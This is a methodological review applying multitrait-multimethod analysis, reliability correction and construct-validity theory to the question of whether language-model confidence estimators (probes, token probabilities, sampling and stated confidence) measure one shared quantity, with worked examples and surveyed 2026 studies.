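Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to narrow down why two measures correlate. They observed that every test combines a trait, the attribute of interest, with a method of measuring it, and that scores vary with both. In one of their examples, schoolchildren rated their classmates. The ratings for courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings for honesty, but at only 0.13 with scores for courtesy on a word-association test. Most of what the ratings had in common seems to have come from the rating procedure rather than from a link between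 courtesy and honesty, perhaps because children gave high marks on everything to classmates they liked.

A researcher who had only the ratings could not have discovered this. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlating every score with every other. The resulting matrix has four kinds of entries.

| Kind of entry | Trait | Method | What can raise it |
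|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Same | Same | Anything that repeats from one measurement to the next |
| Same-trait correlation | Same | Different | The trait, and any overlap between the methods |
| Same-method correlation | Different | Same | The method, and any real relation between the traits |
| Correlation with neither in common | Different | Different | A relation between the traits, or overlap between the methods |

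They give four criteria for reading it:

1. The same-trait correlations should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. This is evidence of convergent validity.
2. Each same-trait correlation should be higher than the correlations that either measure has with scores that differ from it in both trait and method.
3. A measure should correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits.
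4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

The last three concern discriminant validity. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) list a fifth criterion as a corollary of the fourth: the average same-method correlation should be similar for every method. If it is much higher for one method, that method probably has a large effect on its scores.

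Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second criterion, even though it sounds easy to meet. For example, three subtests of social intelligence correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of mental alertness that used different methods. The positive correlations among the social subtests were therefore no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

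### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to know whether probes, token probabilities and samples measure the same kind of confidence. They choose perceived ambiguity as a second trait, meaning how far the model treats a question as having more than one reading. They use all three methods to measure both traits in one model, on the same questions.

| Method | Confidence that the answer is correct | Perceived ambiguity of the question |
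|---|---|---|
| Probe | Output of a probe for correct answers | Output of a probe for questions that people find ambiguous |
| Token probability | Probability of the model's answer | Probability of "yes" when asked whether the question has several readings |
| Sampling | Share of sampled answers that agree | How often sampled restatements of the question disagree |

The researchers reverse the ambiguity scores so that a high score means a clear question and the correlations are positive. All the numbers below are invented, and entries of the same kind have the same value to make the pattern easy to see. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

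| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Probe, confidence | (0.95) | | | | | |
| 2. Probe, ambiguity | 0.60 | (0.95) | | | | |
| 3. Token probability, confidence | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.95) | | | |
| 4. Token probability, ambiguity | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.95) | | |
| 5. Sampling, confidence | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.95) | |
| 6. Sampling, ambiguity | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.95) |

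The first criterion is met because all six same-trait correlations are 0.55, and the second is met because 0.55 is well above 0.20. The third is not met, because the probe's confidence score correlates more strongly with its ambiguity score (0.60) than with confidence measured by sampling (0.55). The fourth cannot be tested with two traits, because a single pair has only one correlation and so no pattern. The fifth is met because the average same-method correlation is 0.60 for every method.

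In the full matrix, the three confidence scores share something that they don't share with the ambiguity scores, but the method affects each score at least as much. Someone who had correlated only the confidence scores would have seen 0.55 throughout and might have declared them interchangeable. Campbell and Fiske say that failing the third criterion is probably typical of research on individual differences, so the failure would be a reason to use more than one estimator, not to give up on the construct.

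Other correlations would support different conclusions. If the same-trait correlations fell to 0.20 while the same-method correlations stayed at 0.60, there would be no evidence of a confidence that exists apart from the methods. If the token-probability and sampling scores for confidence correlated at 0.55 but the probe's score correlated with each at only 0.20, confidence might be two quantities, or the probe might just measure it poorly. Finally, if the same-trait and same-method correlations were both low although every score was highly reliable, each confidence score would contain something stable that it shared with neither the other methods' confidence scores nor its own method's ambiguity score. We would expect this result if internal confidence were several quantities.

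Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two methods of measuring a trait fail to converge: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is "not a functional unity" and each method elicits its own tendency. A third method can help to choose between these explanations if it is independent of the other two.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so two estimators can measure the same quantity and still seem barely related. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't random error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring twice, for instance by drawing two separate batches of answers to every question, computing sampling consistency from each and correlating the results. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

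observed correlation = corrected correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives the correlation that error-free versions of the measures would have. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55.

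The corrected correlation is still far from 1, the value expected if the two measures differ only by random error. Cronbach and Meehl set much the same standard in saying that one test can replace another only if neither has appreciable reliable variance of its own. The worked example also fails that standard, since correcting 0.55 for reliabilities of 0.95 raises it only to 0.58.

The correction is sensitive to the reliabilities. If they were 0.3 and 0.4, the same observed correlation of 0.30 would become 0.87, which is high enough that it could suggest a single construct. Reliability also depends on what is repeated. Running an identical prompt twice gives nearly identical token probabilities, and so a reliability close to 1, but rewording the question between runs would give a lower figure.

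The formula also goes wrong when the two measures share errors. For example, semantic entropy and the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one may both be calculated from the same ten samples. If those samples agree more than usual, both scores will overstate the model's confidence. These shared errors make the observed correlation too high, and dividing it by a number below 1 raises it further.

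The correction also does not remove the effect of the method. A probe that always gives high scores to short questions will do so again on a second measurement, so this error counts as reliable variance. Removing it requires measuring a second trait or using some other outside information.

### Separating trait, method and error

Since the 1970s, psychometricians have written the logic of the matrix as a statistical model. Each score is a sum of three parts:

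score = a × trait + b × method + error

The trait and the method are latent variables, which means that researchers infer them from the correlations. The numbers a and b, called loadings, give the strength of each influence. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1, and with traits independent of methods, a² is the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait, b² is the share from the method, and the rest is error. If all measures have the same loadings, the model predicts the three kinds of correlation:

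same trait = a² + b² × (correlation between methods)

same method = a² × (correlation between traits) + b²

neither = a² × (correlation between traits) + b² × (correlation between methods)

These are three equations with four unknowns, so the worked example has more than one solution. The table gives two, and both reproduce every correlation in the matrix exactly.

| | If the methods are uncorrelated | If the traits are uncorrelated |
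|---|---|---|
| Variance due to trait | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Variance due to method | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Variance due to error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correlation between traits | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | 0.33 |

The correlations of 0.20 could come from a real relation between confidence and ambiguity, from overlap between the methods, or from any mixture of the two. The matrix fits all of these explanations, so we can't tell from the matrix whether confidence accounts for more or less of the scores than the method does.

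More traits and methods can help. Two traits and three methods are too few when the loadings may differ. The six measures supply 21 variances and covariances, but the full model has 22 unknowns: six loadings on traits, six on methods, six error variances, one correlation between traits and three between methods. Three traits and three methods give 45 known values and 33 unknowns, so estimation is possible but not guaranteed. If all the loadings happened to be equal, a matrix of any size would leave the same ambiguity as the example.

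The model is also difficult to fit to real data. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. The software often finds no solution or returns impossible values, such as negative error variances. This has happened even with data simulated to fit the model. Many researchers therefore use restricted versions, such as those that assume the methods are uncorrelated or leave out one of the method variables.

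A third version has no method variables and instead lets the errors of measures that use the same method correlate. It has 16 unknowns, and two traits and three methods are enough to estimate them. For the worked example, it would give the first column of the table, with 55% of the variance due to the trait. This result assumes that different methods have nothing in common, which is hard to defend for token probabilities and samples.

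Marsh and colleagues suggest going back to Campbell and Fiske's criteria but applying them to correlations estimated without random error. To do this, researchers collect several indicators for each combination of trait and method, fit a latent-variable model to estimate the correlations, and test each criterion statistically. Marsh and colleagues demonstrate the approach on survey data from 18,047 school students, with five traits, such as interest and self-concept, in each of five subjects.

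An evaluator could get several indicators by fitting probes on separate sets of questions, rewording the prompts used for token probabilities, and drawing several batches of samples. This would address random error but not overlap between methods.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

Psychologists usually correlate scores across people. With language models, researchers can correlate scores across questions put to one model, or correlate average scores across models. The two analyses can disagree. Suppose instruction tuning pushes one model's token probabilities towards 1 without changing their order. Across questions, that model's token probabilities would correlate with the other estimators about as well as before, but its average token probability would now be higher than its other averages would predict from the pattern across models.

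Borsboom (2006) argues in *The Attack of the Psychometricians* that a trait could explain changes within one person or differences between people, and that psychological theory seldom specifies which. Questions are the more useful unit for an honesty evaluation because it judges individual statements.

Differences in model size can also confound analyses across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted latent-factor models to the benchmark scores of many language models. The dominant factor looked like a capability but appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Similarly, if larger models score higher on every confidence estimator, the estimators will correlate across models even if they have nothing else in common.

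Difficulty can similarly make two estimators correlate when questions are the unit of analysis. If each estimator correlates at 0.7 with difficulty and they are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the observed correlation is instead 0.55, holding difficulty constant reduces it to (0.55 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.12.

But researchers may not want to hold difficulty constant. A model that can estimate its chance of being right should be less confident on hard questions, so holding difficulty constant removes part of the construct. Adding ambiguity to the matrix doesn't solve this, because difficulty may affect the confidence scores much more than the ambiguity scores, and difficulty would then look just like a trait. The stricter test for probes, which compares different answers to the same question, works better here too.

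Choosing a second trait is also difficult. Campbell and Fiske recommend including at least two traits that are independent in theory, because this makes the matrix easier to interpret. Ambiguity and confidence are probably related, since a model that represents two readings of a question should be less confident that its answer fits the one the user meant. A trait with no connection to confidence, such as how formal the question sounds, would follow the recommendation. But showing that confidence differs from formality would be of little use, because the measures could more plausibly be tracking difficulty, ambiguity or familiarity with the topic. As Campbell and Fiske say, a study can show only that a trait differs from the other traits in the matrix.

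Deciding which methods count as different is also hard. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree, so agreement between two methods ranges from reliability, when they are nearly identical, to validity, when they are very different. Agreement between token probability and sampling consistency is fairly close to reliability, because both measures come from the same probability distribution.

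Campbell and Fiske argue that some overlap between methods is acceptable in a matrix. If two methods share a source of variance, all the correlations between them should rise, and a researcher can still check whether the same-trait correlations are higher than the rest. This check doesn't work for token probability and sampling consistency. An answer's probability is mathematically related to how often that answer appears in the samples, but neither is mathematically related to the ambiguity scores. The overlap can therefore raise the same-trait correlation without raising the others, which would look like convergent validity. A probe trained to predict sampling consistency has a similar problem. Comparing estimators with less in common, such as sampling consistency and a probe for correct answers, would probably be most informative.

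The line between trait and method depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske mention that some psychologists treat a tendency to agree with every questionnaire item as a nuisance, while others study it. Similarly, if instruction tuning makes a model's token probabilities too high on every question, a researcher studying whether the estimators agree might call this a method effect, while one studying overconfidence might consider it the main finding.

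### Do correlations establish validity?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that researchers in this tradition ask the wrong question. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. No pattern of correlations guarantees either condition.

Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, which underlies their article, gives the full argument. Suppose a theory holds that intelligence is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour, and an IQ test correlates at 0.5 with a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, this match between theory and data makes the test valid, and the account does not require intelligence to exist. Borsboom finds this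 unintelligible, because a test cannot measure people's attitudes to nuclear energy if those attitudes do not exist.

The objection also applies to language models. Question difficulty might affect a probe's score through the wording of the question and affect sampling consistency through the number of plausible answers. The two scores would then correlate, and might pass the first two of Campbell and Fiske's criteria, even if nothing inside the model corresponded to confidence.

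A weighted sum of probe, token-probability and sampling scores can always be computed, and it might even predict errors well, but that would not show that a single internal confidence produced the scores. Borsboom (2006) criticises personality researchers who use principal components analysis, which condenses many scores into a few weighted sums, and then treat the sums as causes of the scores.

One reply from defenders of construct validity is that Cronbach and Meehl asked for experiments and studies of how people reach their answers, as well as correlations. Borsboom and colleagues likewise want research on the processes through which the attribute affects the score. The two sides disagree more about what validity is than about what researchers should do.

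Another reply, *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022), separates two questions that the dispute tends to merge, whether a measure is valid relative to some construct and whether the construct itself is legitimate. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* similarly separates validating tests from evaluating theories, but would also give up the nomological network. So evidence for a good measure of "the probability that this answer is correct" would not show that the model has one internal state that deserves to be called confidence.

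Part of the disagreement is about what can be valid. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, contrasts Borsboom's view that validity belongs to the test itself with the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that it belongs to the inferences people draw from test scores. An honesty evaluation needs validity in both senses.

Borsboom also distinguishes validity, a property a test either has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has it. Correlations can still help with validation. Campbell and Fiske compare using a single method to looking at a distorted room with one eye, since rooms of many different shapes would look the same. A second viewpoint rules out most of those shapes. Similarly, agreement between independent methods rules out many explanations of a score, though difficulty would remain a possible explanation if it affected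 both methods.

The causal definition has its own practical weakness. It counts a measure as valid if the attribute affects the score at all, however much noise and method variance the score also contains. Borsboom accepts this and says that validity is not a matter of degree. Knowing that a precise estimator and a very noisy one are both valid would therefore not help an evaluator choose between them. The evaluator would still have to compare their reliability and method variance.

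A correlation matrix can count strongly against a shared construct, since two reliable estimators that don't correlate across varied questions could hardly both respond mainly to the same quantity. But the objection seems right on its main point, that a matrix can't establish a shared construct without evidence that changing the quantity changes the scores. That evidence should be easier to get from language models than from people, because researchers can alter a model's hidden states and run the same question again with everything else unchanged.

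### Uses on language models so far

Researchers have started to apply these methods to language models, but mostly to traits other than confidence. The study closest to a full design is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviours such as refusing requests and adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers yielded five traits. For each trait, Contreras compared the models' self-descriptions with ratings of their actual responses by 151 people and three language models.

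The self-descriptions were highly consistent but were only weakly related to behaviour. Human and model judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits. The self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Unreliable ratings could have hidden a stronger relation, so Contreras corrected for unreliability. Four of the five correlations stayed weak, between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rose from 0.40 to 0.71, but with only 25 models the uncorrected figure could easily be due to chance.

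Contreras measured the intended traits with both direct statements and short scenarios. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A questionnaire can therefore be very reliable in one format and still not correlate with the same questionnaire in another format.

Contreras also used a test that would suit any three estimators of confidence. If three measures reflect a single factor, with positive loadings a, b and c, their correlations are ab, ac and bc. Because no loading exceeds 1, each correlation should be at least the product of the other two. For a trait that Contreras calls responsiveness, self-description correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings, which correlated at 0.59 with the human raters' scores. With a single factor, self-description and the human raters' scores should have correlated at about 0.3 or higher. The correlation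 was 0.18, but the uncertainty was too large to reject a single factor.

Passing this test is weak evidence for a single factor, though, because whenever three positive correlations satisfy the inequality, some set of three loadings reproduces them exactly. The three correlations of 0.55 in the worked example pass easily, even though method accounts for at least 40% of the variance in both solutions. A stricter test of the single-factor hypothesis requires a fourth estimator or a second trait.

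Two other works from 2026 use the matrix's terms but lack some of its four kinds of entry. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a questionnaire about online product recommendations, with items on usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy. They report that the answers mostly met the standards for convergent and discriminant validity. But every item used the same seven-point agreement scale, so the study couldn't separate the effects of the traits from those of the method.

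Li and colleagues' data collection also shows how unclear the unit of analysis can be. The models gave nearly the same answers each time, even at other temperatures. To get enough variation for the statistics, the researchers began each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model answer the rest in light of it. The runs therefore differed because of the answers the researchers supplied, not because they came from different respondents.

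*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for evaluating language models in general. It groups nine existing metrics by trait, such as instability or alignment, and names the method each one uses. For example, one metric for instability uses paraphrases and another uses translation. But no method appears under two traits, so the framework has no correlations between different traits measured by the same method and cannot estimate how much of a score comes from the method.

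None of these works contains a full matrix for confidence, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one. Studies that correlate several estimators of confidence on the same questions supply the same-trait entries. To fill in the rest, researchers would have to measure a second trait on those questions by the same methods and repeat every measurement to find its reliability.

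## How closely do the estimators agree on the same questions?

Several studies from 2026 correlate two or more estimators on the same questions. The correlations range from slightly below zero to about 0.8. They depend heavily on the choice of estimators and on whether the correlation is within one task or across many.

### An audit of three estimators

Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalized confidence, probe confidence and sampling consistency in a single study. Before the tests, they wrote down five hypotheses and the result each one needed to pass. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards.

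The experiment covered five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and six sets of questions. Three sets were factual: questions about well-known subjects, questions about obscure ones, and short questions written to be hard for models. The other three were school arithmetic, easier competition mathematics and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 pairings of a model with a question set had 500 questions, with 300 for training the probe, 100 for calibration and 100 for the final test.

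The researchers measured sampling consistency from ten answers to each question. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. Its training label recorded whether the semantic entropy of the same ten answers was above or below the median for the cell. A high probe score therefore means the model will probably answer consistently, whether or not it is right.

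| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence is stable across three formats, with correlations of at least 0.60 | Falsified: the highest correlation was 0.25 |
| Sampling consistency is the best calibrated, then the probe, then verbalized confidence | Falsified: ECEs of 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, with no clear difference |
| Stated and internal confidence disagree on recognisable kinds of question | Not supported: no pattern recurred across cells |
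| Instruction tuning changes how stated confidence relates to the other readings | Untested: the base model used only two of the five confidence labels |
| Probes become informative at earlier layers for factual questions than for reasoning, and in larger models | Partly supported: earlier for factual questions, but no clear effect of size |

The support for the last hypothesis is fragile. It passed the planned test, which used five layers, but a stricter version gave a p-value of 0.052. The researchers then designed a follow-up with 21 layers. On average, probes became informative 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and 28% for mathematics. Leaving out school arithmetic reduced this gap from 21 percentage points to 13.

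Probe confidence and sampling consistency correlated moderately in most cells. Raw verbalized confidence was nearly unrelated to either. Its correlation with probe confidence across the whole test set was 0.086, which rose to 0.83 after calibration.

### How pooling creates a correlation

Calibration can cause such a jump even if two estimators are unrelated on individual questions. In a hypothetical example, a model answers four easy questions and four hard ones, and states a confidence of either 0.95 or 0.85 each time.

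| Question | Task | Probe confidence | Stated confidence, raw | Stated confidence, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Easy | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Easy | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Easy | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Hard | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Hard | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Hard | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| 8 | Hard | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.2 |

Calibration replaces each stated score with the share of answers that were right when the model gave that score on that task. On a larger sample of easy questions, the model was right on 90% of the answers it rated 0.95 and 70% of those it rated 0.85. On hard questions, the shares were 40% and 20%.

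Within each task, the probe's score has no relation to the stated score, before or after calibration. The raw correlation across all eight questions is also 0. But the correlation between the probe and the calibrated scores across all eight is 0.86. The reason is that a pooled covariance has two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within tasks + covariance between the task averages

The first part is 0 here. Both scores average 0.8 on the easy task and 0.3 on the hard one, each 0.25 away from the overall average of 0.55, so the second part is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Each score has a total variance of 0.0725, so their correlation is 0.0625 / 0.0725 = 0.86.

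The raw stated scores contained no information about which task was harder, and the calibration step added it using the graded answers. Ghosh and colleagues likewise attribute most of their 0.83 to differences in difficulty between cells, so that figure can't count as evidence that the model's stated confidence matches its hidden states.

Differences between tasks aren't always an artefact. If the model had stated lower confidence on the hard task without any calibration, that would be evidence that its statements follow something the probe also detects. To judge individual statements, an evaluator would still need to know how closely the statements and the probe agree within the task.

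Pooling can also hide agreement. Suppose one model states high confidence on everything but has low probe scores, and another states low confidence but has high probe scores. The two estimators could rank the questions identically within each model and still correlate negatively across both. The pooled correlation of 0.086 is therefore a poor estimate of agreement within a cell. Calculating the correlation in each cell and then averaging is safer.

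Even then, some questions in a cell are harder than others, and only comparing several answers to the same question removes that difference.

### What the Brier score separates

The falsified hypothesis about calibration leaves open which estimator was most informative. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer scored 0.8 adds 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. If researchers group the answers into bins by score, they can split the Brier score into three parts:

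Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

With N answers in total and n in a given bin, the parts are:

calibration error = (1/N) × sum over bins of n × (average score in bin − share right in bin)²

resolution = (1/N) × sum over bins of n × (share right in bin − share right overall)²

uncertainty = share right overall × (1 − share right overall)

The first part is usually called "reliability". It is unrelated to reliability in psychometrics, and a low value is good. Resolution is high if the score sorts answers into groups that differ in how often they are right. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and the model's accuracy, so it is the same for every estimator.

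Ghosh and colleagues calculated the split for the 842 test questions that had all three scores.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe confidence | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

The models answered 28.15% of these questions correctly, so uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. For sampling consistency, the three parts give 0.0081 − 0.0637 + 0.2023 = 0.1467. This differs slightly from 0.1465 because scores in the same bin are not identical.

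Giving every answer the score 0.2815 would produce a Brier score of 0.2023. Verbalized confidence improves on this by 15%, the probe by 25% and sampling consistency by 28%. The estimators differ much more in resolution than in calibration error, which is why ranking them by ECE was misleading. In 9 of the 10 cells that supplied these questions, calibrated verbalized confidence never went above 0.50.

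Pooling also affects resolution. In the example with two tasks, a score of 0.8 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one would have a resolution of 0.0625 without distinguishing between questions within either task. Some of the resolution in the table may also come from differences between cells. The 842 questions are a selective sample of the full test set of 3,000.

### Agreement among the internal estimators

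The moderate agreement between probe confidence and sampling consistency in the Qwen models is partly a result of how the probe was trained. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict how much the sampled answers would vary, so the correlation mainly shows how well the probe learned that task. The same level of agreement would be more surprising and more informative if the probe had been trained on correctness.

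The two scores could also agree because both depend on the wording of the question. The researchers checked this by comparing the probes with their word-based classifier. The table gives average AUROCs over the 24 cells with a valid probe.

| | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the question only | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Probe at its best layer | 0.88 | 0.79 |

At the first layer where they became informative, the probes did worse than the word-based classifier in 12 of the 24 cells and tied with it in one. The best-layer figures are more favourable to the probes, but they may overstate performance because each comes from choosing the best of 21 layers on about 100 questions per cell.

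On factual questions, much of the agreement between probe and samples could come from surface features. For example, a classifier could learn that questions about people's occupations tend to produce varied answers, without measuring confidence at all. School arithmetic is a better test because a question's wording is a weak predictor of how consistent the answers will be. The word-based classifier had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63 there, while the probes reached 0.68 to 0.75 at their best layers. The hidden states therefore contain some information about consistency that the question's vocabulary doesn't supply.

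Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 internal estimators on three older chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The four tasks were staying faithful to a supplied document, giving short factual answers, writing long factual answers, and declining to describe things that don't exist. They calculated rank correlations separately for each of the 12 task-model pairs, then averaged them.

Among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, they found three groups:

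| Group | What the scores use |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability and three related scores | Token probabilities, in two cases combined with the similarity of sampled answers |
| An attention score and the length of the answer | How strongly tokens draw on one another inside the model; the number of tokens |
| A contradiction score | Whether sampled answers contradict one another |

The groups largely reflect what the scores are computed from. The correlations of 0.78 or more are between sequence probability and two scores that modify token probabilities. One accounts for whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning of the claim, and the other adjusts the sequence probability by how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Because all three scores use token probabilities, their agreement is closer to reliability than to convergent validity.

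The attention score correlated at 0.61 with answer length, perhaps because it sums contributions from every token. Length is a serious confounder in this study. On the document task, the largest model made unsupported claims in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75 on that task, higher than any uncertainty estimator. Any two scores that grow with length will correlate there, even if they have nothing else in common.

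The contradiction score was only weakly related to the other scores, even though samples and token probabilities come from the same distribution. When answers are longer than a word or two, their wording and length, and the way researchers compare meanings, can apparently matter more than this shared distribution.

Agnimo and colleagues also ranked the estimators by AUROC on each task and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of estimator pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same model, the average τ between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, which means that two tasks' rankings put only about 55% of pairs in the same order. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long answers, 0.66 for short answers, 0.34 for the document task and 0.30 for things that don't exist.

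If all 46 scores measured one quantity and differed only in noise, the least noisy scores should lead on every task. The rankings change between tasks, which is evidence against this simplest single-construct account. But the tasks also involve different kinds of error, such as unsupported claims about a document and wrong dates, and a single quantity need not predict both. Rankings could also change by chance where the gaps between estimators are small.

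The study doesn't settle how hidden states compare with the other readings. Its hidden-state scores measure how unusual an answer's representation is compared with a reference set, and two of them were among the five worst estimators in 10 of the 12 pairings. A classifier trained on hidden states to predict correctness or consistency might have done better.

Scores calculated from samples alone agree fairly well. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade students' answers five times each and calculated 14 measures of uncertainty from the results. Some measures used only the grades, such as the share of runs that gave the most common grade. Others compared the models' written reasons by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by whether one reason entailed another. The average correlations were generally above 0.5 and were highest between measures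 of the same type. As with the estimators built on token probabilities, all 14 measures come from the same five runs, so they share random errors that raise the correlations.

Even without noise, estimators applied to the same computation can disagree, because estimates taken at later stages discard information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from a small Qwen model. On a mathematics question, the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty, but the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result and so didn't reflect that uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same position, so the probabilities showed uncertainty only about wording. These cases are illustrations and don't establish how often such disagreements occur.

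The internal estimators agree well when they share components and moderately or weakly when they don't, so they aren't interchangeable. This pattern could reflect either a single quantity measured with a lot of method variance or several related quantities. The most useful comparison would be within one task, between sampling consistency and a probe trained on correctness, but these studies don't include it.

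### Agreement with stated confidence

Zhang and colleagues made the widest comparison of verbalized confidence with an internal estimator. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks. On the eight tasks with fixed options, they compared each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to the option it chose.

The two scores' averages for each combination of task, model and prompt correlated at 0.48 across combinations. Across the individual questions within a combination, the two scores correlated at only 0.135 on average.

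The higher figure is partly a result of pooling base and instruction-tuned models. The averages correlated at 0.26 among base models and at about zero among instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuned models have higher token probabilities, averaging about 0.88 compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for base models, and they usually state higher confidence too. Combining the two types therefore produces a correlation, as combining easy and hard questions does. An evaluator can use this correlation to infer which type of model gave an answer, but it is very little help in judging whether a particular confidence statement fits the model's token probabilities.

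Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak agreement on single questions to compression, because both sets of scores tend to bunch near the top of their scales. Compression lowers a correlation only when different levels of confidence get the same reported number, or when the real differences shrink and the noise does not. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards the average, for example, would leave the correlation unchanged.

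Suppose a model's token probabilities on six questions are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If it states its confidence out of 10 as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation between the two measures is 1. If it states 8 for the first five questions and 10 for the last, the correlation falls to 0.65, although the two measures never rank a pair of questions in opposite orders. If token probabilities are spread evenly and the model states 10 only for the 1% of questions where they are highest, and 8 for the rest, the correlation is only about 0.17. Compressing stated confidence into a few values could therefore, in principle, produce a correlation as low as 0.135 even if the two measures never ranked any pair in opposite orders.

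The evidence suggests that the narrow spread of stated scores partly explains the weak agreement between estimators. In a regression on 363 combinations, 28 predictors together explained about half of the variation in the correlations, and combinations with more widely spread stated scores tended to have higher correlations. Changes between model versions fit this pattern. The average correlation fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for Qwen3, and the standard deviation of stated scores in the 14-billion-parameter base models fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points. Both figures rose from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. But these are observed associations, and the researchers didn't test whether widening a model's scores would improve agreement.

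Scores spread over more of the scale also came with larger gaps between stated confidence and token probability, because a model that uses the whole scale has more room to overstate or understate its confidence. Ranking questions in the right order isn't enough for an honesty evaluation if the model states 90% whenever its internal confidence is 60%.

On the two tasks with free answers, Zhang and colleagues measured internal confidence by semantic entropy over five samples, reversed so that high values mean high confidence. The table gives this measure's correlation with stated confidence, averaged over ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models.

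| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Questions about a passage, asked in conversation | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The trivia result for instruction-tuned models is one of the strongest in these studies, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.59. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over the five samples, which removes some random error and may have affected the results. They also attached random confidence scores to the example answers in the prompt, which may have led base models in particular to state random scores.

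A further test on one Qwen model is weak evidence that entropy and token probability reflect different kinds of confidence, because it compared them with different stated scores. Stated confidence was positively correlated with the probability of the chosen option in 15 of 16 settings. For the entropy comparison, the model stated its confidence in every option separately, and the average was negatively correlated with reversed entropy (where higher means more confident) in 11 of 16. A model that is sure of one option out of four might state 10, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 2.5, while an unsure model might state 5 for each. We should therefore expect a negative correlation from a consistent model.

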